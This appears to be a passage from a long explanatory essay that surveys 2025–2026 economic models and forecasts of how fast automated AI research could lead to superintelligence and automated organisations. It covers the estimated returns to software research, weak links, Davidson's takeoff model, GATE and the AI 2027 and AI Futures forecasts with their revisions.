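Nobody can measure λ and β well separately, but whether progress accelerates depends only on their ratio, which can be estimated from past growth. If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate, research effort must have grown just fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty. In that case, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

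Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assumed that the efficiency of AI software tripled every year while research inputs also tripled. That gives a ratio of 1, the border between speeding up and slowing down. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, got 1.07 from slightly different data.

That difference means little because the estimates are so uncertain. The other published estimates that Tadepalli lists have central values of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, and one of the vision estimates has a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Even the most basic input, how much more efficient AI software becomes each year, has estimates from 1.5 times to 10 times, depending partly on whether researchers look at small or large models and whether they count only the first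 phase of training.

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues also asked whether AI is already useful enough to sustain its own acceleration. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If λ/β is 1, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort for progress to accelerate without outside help, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

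The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold gain, which is about 9 percent per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

At 15 percent per point, the staff would have had to become about 11 times as productive. Anthropic's later Slack polls gave a similar figure of 12, but they are weak evidence, and the staff were by then using a newer model, which probably had a higher score. Still, 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and a point gained recently is probably worth more than one gained in early 2025. The calculation suggests that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but it is a poor guide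 to 2027.

### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, with every gain feeding immediately into further research. In practice, a laboratory must train, test and deploy a model before the model can help build the next one. Ord calls this interval the "generation time" and shows that a singularity is impossible unless it shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Suppose that each model is twice as capable as the one before, but that no laboratory can train and test a model in less than a month. Capability could then double up to twelve times a year, growing about 4,000-fold, but its growth rate could not keep rising. A law that required a month of safety tests before a laboratory could use a new model in its own research would impose the same limit, even if training took only an afternoon.

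Ord also shows that progress can stay faster than exponential forever without reaching a singularity. The standard equation excludes this possibility because it allows only simple powers of A. If the growth rate rose with the logarithm of A instead, progress would keep accelerating but would not become infinite in finite time. Ord models only AI, so his results limit how fast capability can grow after the first stage but don't cover how fast companies would use it.

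He also raises a more awkward problem with the equation. Because A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and individual AI researchers need not become more intelligent. Tadepalli points out that this implies a laboratory with enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems implausible. Ord regards the equation as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, but nobody has a good equation for that.

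The equation also omits the compute needed for experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If there were a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips for their experiments, most of them would spend their time waiting. Economists' estimates of how far extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments are inconclusive.

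### Weak links

Waiting for experiments is an example of a weak link, a task that nobody has sped up and that so limits the pace of the whole process. Suppose a company takes 100 days to bring out a new product, and AI makes 90 of those days' work 100 times faster. The 90 days become 0.9 of a day and the other 10 do not change, so the product takes 10.9 days and the company is about 9 times as fast. Even if AI were infinitely fast, the 10 days would remain, so the company could never be more than 10 times as fast.

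Speeding up the last few tasks helps a company far more than speeding up the early ones. If AI sped up 99 percent of the work, the company would be 50 times as fast. Going from 90 to 99 percent would add much more speed than going from zero to 90 percent, even though it covers only a tenth as much of the work.

Software development already shows something of this kind. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. If programmers worked 2.8 times as fast and the rest of a release took as long as before, a 30 percent rise in releases would imply that coding had made up about 36 percent of the work. That share is plausible for a team that also has to test its product, discuss it with customers and agree on what to build. But activity is a loose measure of speed, and some of the extra code may have been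 unnecessary. In either case, estimating the growth in released software from coding activity alone would give far too high a figure.

Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), puts weak links into a model of AI research. In his model, research keeps accelerating only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Efficiency is how much research AI does with a given amount of compute on the tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit progress, while if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

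Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days. He attributes slightly under half of this growth to software and the rest to extra compute, which he holds fixed in his estimate.

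Acceleration requires a return above 1 for each form of progress. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and, as mentioned earlier, 1.07 for efficiency. When he allowed for uncertainty by drawing the inputs 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws, and efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent. He warns that the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, most of which is old and noisy.

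On these figures, the weak links in AI research would disappear quickly, and the greater risk to the feedback loop would be that the software stopped getting cheaper to run. That conclusion depends heavily on measuring a task's difficulty by its length. Greenblatt's results suggest that how easily someone can check the work also matters. If research taste is difficult for reasons largely unrelated to task length, the last few weak links could remain after many doublings of the time horizon. Tadepalli's model also covers only AI research, so it leaves out weak links that hospitals have and laboratories don't.

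### Jones's argument and the replies to it

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) applies the idea of weak links to the whole economy. Computers already do some things at enormous speed, he writes, but "we humans must still decide what matrix to invert". He argues that economic growth will speed up only once AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links, so the largest gains will come late. He thinks the dangers could come sooner. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system well before it could run a bank.

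His evidence comes from past growth in the United States. He and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti found that automation contributed around half of it, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave at Princeton. Growth has not exploded, even though machines have long been replacing people.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, also found that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. A machine that gains 3 percent a year on a worker doubles its relative productivity in about 23 years. They therefore see automation as valuable but slow. Each task that passes from people to machines begins to improve faster, while the tasks that people keep make up a growing share of the cost.

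The resulting forecasts are modest. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) quotes two from the paper: output 4 percent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. He attributes most of the divide between economists and AI researchers to how seriously economists take weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, named after Moore's law, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. At that rate, the economy would double in less than six years, which is extraordinary by historical standards.

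Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's argument but thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones allows for. The two can agree that the last few links set the pace and still disagree by decades about when AI will take them over. A trend from the age of tractors and spreadsheets is good evidence about machines that each do a few things, but weaker evidence about a system that might learn most office jobs within the same few years.

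Another disagreement is about how easily an economy can replace one kind of work with another. The example of the 100-day product assumes that the mixture of work is fixed. Real companies can often use more of what has become cheap and less of what is still expensive. A furniture maker might run a thousand computer simulations of a chair and build two prototypes where it used to build ten. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when no substitution is possible. Epoch AI uses 0.61 in its economic model. With that value and the usual formula, making 90 percent of the work 100 times as fast would make overall productivity about 35 times as high, compared with 9 times when the mixture is fixed.

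Jones's argument still holds after this change, since 35 is far below 100 and the remaining tenth of the work now accounts for about 40 percent of the cost. But the size of the delay depends on a number that economists estimated mainly from how companies have replaced people with machines in the past, and no one knows whether that estimate will hold for AI.

### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

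Most of these models give a pace of change rather than the time between two levels of automation. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the time from when AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them. Automated AI research probably falls between these two points, so his model would usually give a shorter time from automated research to the end point. The end point is a capability, and it leaves out physical work and the time organisations take to adopt AI.

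The model works with effective compute, which is the amount of compute used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson's method has three main steps:

1. He estimates how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that could do all cognitive tasks, and how much less would be enough for 20 percent of them.
2. He projects how fast effective compute will grow as companies spend more, chips improve and software becomes more efficient.
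3. He lets AI speed up that growth as it takes over more tasks, both by doing research and by attracting more investment.

The interval is the time it takes to cross the gap in effective compute. If the gap were 10,000-fold and effective compute grew tenfold every year, crossing it would take four years. If, after two years, AI's help raised the growth to a hundredfold a year, crossing it would take three years in total. Davidson's central estimate of the interval was only a few years, and Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives that estimate as four years.

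Newer inputs mostly bring the dates forward. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and software efficiency in frontier models grows between 2.5-fold and tenfold a year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that effective compute grows 10- to 50-fold a year. A 10,000-fold gap would then take between 2.4 and 4 years to cross, even without any acceleration from AI. Faster growth brings both ends of the interval forward, the later end by more. But if power shortages or a lack of money stopped the growth of compute, and software efficiency only tripled each year, the same gap would take more than eight years.

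The size of the gap is the weakest part of the method. Nobody has trained an AI that can do all cognitive tasks, so nobody knows how much compute that would take. Even the starting point is hard to recognise. Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's own research work, but we can infer little from that about the share of cognitive tasks AI could do across the economy.

Epoch AI's GATE, which Erdil and colleagues presented in 2025, shares with Davidson's model the main idea that more effective compute lets AI do more tasks. It is an integrated assessment model, which links AI development to the economy much as climate economists link the climate to the economy. Investment pays for chips and research, the resulting AI automates tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Davidson mainly asked how quickly AI would become able to do everything, whereas GATE can also be used to study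 what would happen to output and investment along the way. Both models include moderate weak links. Tadepalli notes that models of this family set the elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and 0.67, so any short interval in them does not result from ignoring the weak links that worry Jones.

### From AI to the rest of the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader model than Davidson's earlier one. It treats the economy as a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips help researchers improve software. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

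In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, software research was fully automated, along with just 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The model reached a singularity within six years. Weak links did not prevent this as long as automation advanced fast enough. This is a direct answer to Jones, although he would presumably dispute that condition.

The six-year figure is the closest that any of the 2026 papers comes to estimating the time from automated AI research to automated organisations, but it has a different end point. Growth could begin to accelerate while people still did 95 percent of the work outside software, so the result gives no date for organisations without human workers. It does suggest that automated research might transform the economy before such organisations exist, and that a small amount of automation outside software could have a large effect.

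Trammell and Korinek conclude in their literature review, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did the research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research as well would speed this up, but might not be enough by itself. Some economists even doubt that research contributes much to growth.

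*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, by the research group Forethought, gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress. The odds are about 50 percent for the software loop alone, about 65 percent for a loop in which AI also improves the design of chips, and about 80 percent for one in which AI helps produce more chips. These figures are judgements that Forethought supports with qualitative explanations.

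The loops with better odds are likely to be slower, since a company can copy a new program in seconds but needs years to build a chip factory. They also depend on local residents and regulators. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by The Economist, which found that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If the software loop dies out, the time between the stages may depend as much on planning permission as on research.

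*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also sketches feedback through the wider economy, but its 15 percent threshold concerns AI alone. Little evidence was available on the wider feedback. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

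*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, and that most objections were unlikely to be decisive. It also concluded that high confidence was unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks. Broad replacement of labour is a demanding condition because it assumes that the skills AI gains in the laboratory will be useful elsewhere.

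Cunningham and his colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. They think the two may not improve together. The software loop needs only the narrow kind. An AI could get much better at making training runs cheaper, where a computer can check every result, while hardly improving at negotiating with suppliers or calming an angry customer. AI research would then advance quickly while most organisations stayed much as they are now.

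They consider this kind of narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would make the interval between automated research and automated organisations long, even if research were moving extraordinarily fast. But they say it could end abruptly if a narrow system, optimising for better benchmark scores, discovered a way for AI to learn from very few examples and to keep learning on the job. An AI that could learn a new trade in a week would be easy to use outside research.

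## The AI 2027 forecast and the AI Futures Model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its coding in March 2027 and has a superintelligence by December. The calculation behind the story, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), is the most detailed published attempt to estimate how quickly AI that is good at research would become good at everything else. Its median estimate was about a year from automated coding to superintelligence. The group has since rebuilt the calculation, and the median is now longer.

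### Four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland began at automated coding, one step before automated research, and marked the path from there with four milestones:

1. A superhuman coder does the coding for AI research as well as the best human coder, but 30 times as fast. Using 5 percent of its compute, the company can run 30 copies for each of its human researchers.
2. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard in everything the best human AI researcher does, including choosing experiments.
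3. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than any human one. If the company's best researcher is worth three times as much as its median researcher, this AI must be worth about nine times as much as the best.
4. An artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

AI research no longer requires people at the second milestone, so the time between automated research and general ability is the time from the second milestone to the fourth. None of the milestones is about running an organisation.

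### How a century of work fits into a year

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need without help from AI, with a fixed research staff and no extra compute for training. They then divided that time by the progress multiplier, which is the speed-up from AI's help. The multiplier rises during each step because the AI doing the research improves.

| Step | Work for humans alone (80% interval) | Multiplier | Median time with AI |
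|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5, rising to 25 | 0.3 years |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25, rising to 250 | 0.3 years |
| To superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250, rising to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

In the first step, the multiplier has to grow fivefold over four years' worth of work. If it grows by the same factor with each year of work completed, that factor is about 1.5.

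| Year of human work | Multiplier | Time it takes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 to 7.5 | 2.0 months |
| Second | 7.5 to 11.2 | 1.3 months |
| Third | 11.2 to 16.7 | 0.9 months |
| Fourth | 16.7 to 25 | 0.6 months |

The total is 4.8 months, or 0.4 years. A formula gives the same answer in one line, where H is the years of human work and m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers at the start and end:

time = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

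The published median for this step is lower, at 0.3 years, because Kokotajlo and Lifland also allowed a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, in which case the step takes no time. Including that chance lowers the median amount of work from 4 years to about 3.4, which takes 0.34 years. For the other two steps, the formula gives 0.30 and 0.16 years, the same as the published medians.

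The last step contains by far the most work but takes the least time, because by then research is going at least 250 times as fast as it would with people alone. The short interval therefore depends heavily on the multiplier continuing to rise. If the multiplier stopped at 25, the 114 years of work that remain after automated research would take about four and a half years.

With the multipliers that Kokotajlo and Lifland chose, those 114 years take well under a year. Adding their medians for the last two steps gives five and a half months. Counting from their median date for the superhuman researcher (July 2027) to their median date for superintelligence (April 2028) gives nine months. Neither figure is the median time between the two milestones, because medians do not add or subtract reliably. Given a superhuman coder in March 2027, their 80 percent interval for the arrival of superintelligence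 ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

### Where the numbers come from

The arithmetic is simple, but almost every number in it is a judgement. The four years for the first step come from a list of four reasons why a superhuman coder might or might not be close to a superhuman researcher:

| What the coder lacks | Chance | Time for humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | None |
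| Skills it could learn with new training tasks and no more compute than before | 25% | 2 years |
| Skills that take much more compute to train | 30% | About 5 years |
| Something that needs a scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | About 5 years |

In the last case, for example, training methods that work for code might fail for research because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests but not whether a paper matters. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that such a problem would take people years but not decades to solve, since researchers had overcome similar barriers in game-playing AI over the previous decade. The comparison is reasonable, but games have scores, and research might be difficult because it lacks one.

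AI 2027 derives the 19 years for the second step from an assumption about diminishing returns. The assumption is that by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, the field will have done about 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 pace. People would then need 5 more years to build AI that matches the best researcher, which would increase the total by half, to 15 years. The second step is a jump twice as large, so the total would have to grow by half two more times, to 22.5 years and then to about 34, which is 19 years more than 15. If the first jump took people 10 years instead of 5, the total would have to double twice, from 20 years to 80, and the second step would take 60 years of human work.

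The multipliers come from guesses and small surveys. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times as fast but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments and think about the results. Most of the gain would come from wasting less compute, for example by finding a bug before an experiment starts rather than the next morning. They multiplied their estimates for these savings, got 5.8, and settled on a multiplier of 5.

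The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, which the forecasters thought was too high, so they turned to surveys. A researcher who works 30 times as fast has only a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought. They used informal polls about working with less compute to estimate that this would cut the gain from 30 times to about 7. Having 30 times as many researchers would triple that, making everyone as good as the best would multiply it by 2.5, and the blind spots that identical copies share would roughly halve it, giving 26. A separate survey of five people who had worked at leading AI companies gave 24 after adjustments, and the forecasters chose 25.

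The agreement between 24 and 26 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes from asking eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if all their colleagues were as good as the best. The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 are extrapolated from answers to a similar question, to levels of ability that no human researcher has had.

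Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch to estimate how long the first two steps would take. The forecasters' combined medians were 0.55 years and 1 year, compared with 0.3 years for each step in the main forecast. On these estimates the interval would be longer, but still too short for a government to pass many laws.

### Why research taste matters most

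The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, replaced the separate guesses for each step with one continuous simulation in three stages. In the first stage, AI improves at coding until it can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff, which makes it an automated coder. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researchers, and AI research no longer needs people. In the third, AI continues to improve itself, becoming top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and eventually superintelligence.

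The new model includes the growth of the company's compute, which the 2025 forecast had left out. It also makes the first two milestones easier to reach by no longer requiring the AIs to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. An automated coder only needs to be as productive as the human coding staff, and a superhuman researcher only needs to match the best people.

Research taste is central because a company with unlimited coders soon has more experiments ready than it has chips to run them on. If it has enough compute for 100 experiments a month, more code will not raise that number, but an AI that picks the 100 most informative experiments and draws the right conclusions from them can still speed up research. Faster research helps the company build an AI with better taste, which then picks better experiments, but ideas also get harder to find along the way.

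To see which effect is stronger, the AI Futures Project calculated how long each doubling of research speed would take compared with the one before, if taste were the only thing improving after automation. In the median case the ratio is:

2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

The 0.315 represents how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the 0.248 represents how quickly taste improves as AI advances. The first number is larger, so each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the last. In the 2025 forecast, the corresponding ratio of the first to the second was about 0.7, so each doubling took less time than the last.

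If the first doubling takes six months and the ratio is 0.7, the fifth doubling takes about six weeks, and all five take less than a year and a half. At a ratio of 1.2, the fifth takes a year, and all five take almost four years. Progress in the new model is faster than the second calculation suggests, because growing compute and better coding also contribute. With them, AI can reach superintelligence even when improvements in taste alone would have diminishing returns.

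The change came mainly from a new way of estimating how fast taste improves. In the 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland had worked backwards from their guess about the first step, so their intuition about a few years of human work also shaped their estimates for all the later steps. For the new model, they looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on various measures. This is better evidence, but it may not apply to research taste, which is harder to measure and train than most of the skills on which AI has already moved through that range.

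The simulations vary widely around the median. Doublings speed up through taste alone in 38 percent of them, and in 17 percent the speed-up is at least as sharp as in the 2025 forecast. By coincidence, the model also gives a 38 percent chance that the interval from superhuman coder to superintelligence is as short as the 2025 median of about a year. In other simulations the acceleration fades, and superintelligence arrives only after more chips become available.

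Lifland published both the model's results with his own inputs and his overall view, which allows for things the model leaves out:

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He therefore gave a 40 percent chance to an interval of three years or more. These figures start at automated coding, so the time from automated research would be shorter, by an amount that varies between simulations. Kokotajlo held similar views, adjusted for his own inputs. He also said he trusted the model less for the speed of this stage than for the date of automated coding.

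Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and use the same model and evidence. They disagree most about how quickly AI's research taste improves, which nobody has measured directly. On the model's scale, Kokotajlo's median was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland said this was by far the most important input for the time from automated coder to superintelligence. Changing only this input from Kokotajlo's value to Lifland's lengthened that time from 1 year to 1.75 years.

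### The updates of 2026

The forecasts changed quickly in 2026, mostly in their starting date. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's time horizons had been growing faster than either man had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

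Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved forward by about a year and a half. Because both dates moved by about the same amount, the forecasters probably changed their minds about when the process starts rather than how long it takes, although Kokotajlo did make changes that slightly sped up the later stages.

In August, the AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, because nobody knows what time horizon such a coder would need. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain beyond normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which would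 take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledged that it might have been biased towards confirming its existing views, though it had tried not to look at results while choosing most of the inputs. The speed-up method is also very sensitive to its starting value. Anthropic's staff guessed, in the Slack polls that METR distrusted, that they were already working 12 times as fast. If that were true of programmers now, the method would put the automated coder only about four months away.

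Two other changes in August affected the interval itself, in opposite directions. An unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research suggested that AI's research taste was improving faster than Lifland had thought, so he raised his value from 2.1 to 2.3. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast as a third author, chose 2.69, and Kokotajlo stayed at 3.0. According to Halstead, the preliminary results showed Claude Opus 5 matching human experts on research tasks whose answers can be checked. This is surprising because Greenblatt had estimated only months earlier that AI was at least several years from matching the best experts' taste, though he had emphasised research that is hard to check, where AI may still be much weaker.

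The other change made the interval longer. Until August, every software improvement in the model took effect immediately. The AI Futures Project then added the time it takes to retrain an AI model, which is part of what Ord calls the generation time. This makes very short intervals less likely. Halstead suspected that the forecast still omitted similar delays, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI.

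The group also checked its 2025 story against events and found that progress had been about 70 to 90 percent as fast as the story predicted. At 75 percent of the predicted pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. This comparison is some evidence that the story was right about the early steps, which depend on coding, but it cannot test the multipliers of 25 and above, since no AI has come near them.

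The August update also clarified that all its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out delays such as OpenAI's pauses in training and any treaty or law that slows AI down. Such delays would make the dates later and might lengthen the interval too, because governments would have more reason to intervene once AI was visibly improving itself.

### The bet against bottlenecks

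The best-known criticism of the 2025 forecast is that the parts of the work AI cannot speed up would limit the overall speedup. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and the blogger Steve Newman based *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) on it. He argued that a multiplier of 2,000 is possible only if AI speeds up almost every detail of the work. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the parts that AI could not speed up would have to take less than one of those hours.

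Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a simpler version of this objection. They argued that even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up at all, progress can still more than double if AI chooses much better experiments, because each one then yields more information. Newman replied that this works if progress depends only on the number and quality of experiments. But building a real model, he argued, also involves collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking for safety, and better experiments do not make up for delays in all of these. He also expected choosing experiments to be a skill that AI would learn late, after it had learned to carry them out.

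In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt pointed out that the definitions of the milestones already deal with most of this. A superhuman AI researcher must be at least as good as people at any task that would otherwise hold research back. An AI that is very good at designing experiments but very bad at cleaning data has not reached the milestone if the research depends on clean data. Newman accepted the point in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew his claim that weak links would limit the speed-up once each milestone had been reached.

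He said instead that he might raise his estimate of how long it would take to reach the milestones. This affects the length of the interval as well as its starting date. Greenblatt thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. If so, AI would be able to do nearly all office work at about the time it automated AI research, leaving hardly any interval before general ability. But the first stage would be much harder to reach, and there would be no superhuman AI researcher to help reach it. If a superhuman AI researcher is defined more narrowly, the first stage comes sooner and more of the difficulty lies after it.

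Newman still doubted the highest multipliers. They require AI to learn far more from each experiment while its supply of chips stays almost constant, and to find a way around any shortage of data. Greenblatt thought this was plausible. He guessed that the best employee at an AI company uses compute about 10 times as well as the median one, and he saw no sign that the differences shrink near the top. If an AI's lead over the best employee were twice the best employee's lead over the median, it would use compute 100 times as well as the best employee (two successive factors of 10). Both were extrapolating from human researchers to something no one has observed, and neither had a measurement that could settle their disagreement.

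Another weakness, more relevant to organisations, is that the 2025 forecast allows surprisingly little improvement for its last step, in which AI that is already far better than people at research becomes equally good at everything else. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this step would take about half as much improvement as going from a superhuman researcher to a superintelligent one, because they expected many research skills to carry over to other fields.

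Lifland later agreed that they had not justified this claim thoroughly, and gave two reasons to believe it. An AI that can manage long research projects in many different situations must have general planning skills and persistence, which would be useful elsewhere. And once AI learns from less data than people need, it can pick up the knowledge of a new field very quickly. The first reason is convincing for work that resembles research, such as engineering or market analysis, and the second is convincing where someone has written the knowledge down. Fast learning helps less with facts like which of a builder's subcontractors always finishes late, which an AI might have to discover by hiring them.

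### The errors the authors conceded

The AI Futures Project also found mistakes in its 2025 work, mainly in the part that predicted when the superhuman coder would arrive. With median inputs, the old model gave a date of January 2027, and the December 2025 model gave December 2031. About two years of this five-year difference arose because the old model overestimated how much AI would speed up research before that milestone.

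One cause was that the old model did not properly account for diminishing returns. It implied that if AI doubled the productivity of software research, software would improve twice as fast for ever. The group said it had not realised it was making this assumption. Another cause was a bug in how the model filled in the values between AI's current contribution and that of a superhuman coder. The bug accounted for about half of the difference in those values, and the rest came from a choice of method that the group now considers too optimistic.

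The other three years came in roughly equal parts from updating inputs, expecting slower growth in compute and staff, and accounting for the compute that experiments need. In 2025, Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than his model's, because he had allowed for mistakes he could not identify. He and his co-authors still regard the model as the best available and still adjust its results by hand.

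These corrections are a reason to be careful with the one-year interval in the 2025 forecast, though none applies to it directly. The interval had its own method, which allowed for diminishing returns in its later steps. But the model was off by five years on the easier question, which had benchmarks to extrapolate, so it probably deserves less trust on the harder one. The training time that the group added in August shows that the later stages had omissions too.

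### From cognitive ability to an organisation without people

All the end points in these forecasts are abilities at cognitive tasks, and the definition of top-expert-dominating AI shows how much can remain to be done after AI has them. Such an AI must be able to automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. But it only has to be able to do any 10 percent of them at once, using half of the country's AI compute.

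An AI that only just met this standard might therefore do only about a fifth of American remote jobs at once, even if it used every suitable chip in the country and none were needed for research. A company might know that AI could replace its whole office and still be unable to buy enough of it. More efficient software could end the shortage quickly, but a laboratory whose research was accelerating might prefer to keep its compute for itself.

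Several other things would have to happen after this milestone before a ferry company could run without people. The AI would need access to the company's bookings, contracts and accounts, and time to learn what the records leave out. The company's owners would have to trust it to set fares and settle disputes with the harbour. Regulators would have to accept a ship without a human captain, and insurers would have to cover it. Someone would also have to build machines to tie up the ferry and repair its engines. The AI Futures Model doesn't estimate how long any of this would take.

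The AI Futures Model discusses the automation of hardware and of the wider economy mostly as something that would bring superintelligence sooner. Its calculations leave out AI that designs better chips, AI that helps to manufacture them, and general economic automation. Lifland thinks these would take longer to have an effect than better software but could still make a substantial difference within a year. They are a main reason he raised his chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the automated coder from 43 to 60 percent. Halstead thinks that including faster chip production would make it quite unlikely that top-expert-dominating AI would take more than five years to follow the automated coder. To allow for this, he capped the interval at two, five or ten years in three quarters of his simulations.

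The slower the path to superintelligence, the more work organisations may have automated by the time it arrives. If software improvements alone are enough, superintelligence comes quickly and most organisations will have changed little. If they are not enough, AI has to help build chips and expand the economy first, so a good deal of ordinary work would be automated before superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, follows a path of that kind, though it is a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario are still in paid work by the mid-2030s, so most jobs disappear years before superintelligence exists. But 8 percent of Americans is about 27 million people at today's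 population, enough for many organisations to keep a few human workers.

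## Ajeya Cotra's six milestones and Timothy B. Lee's objections

Unlike the AI Futures Model, Ajeya Cotra's forecasts also cover physical work in the mines, power plants and chip factories that AI depends on. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a 2026 essay for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she measures how automated a field is by how much its output would fall if every human in it stopped working.

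### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

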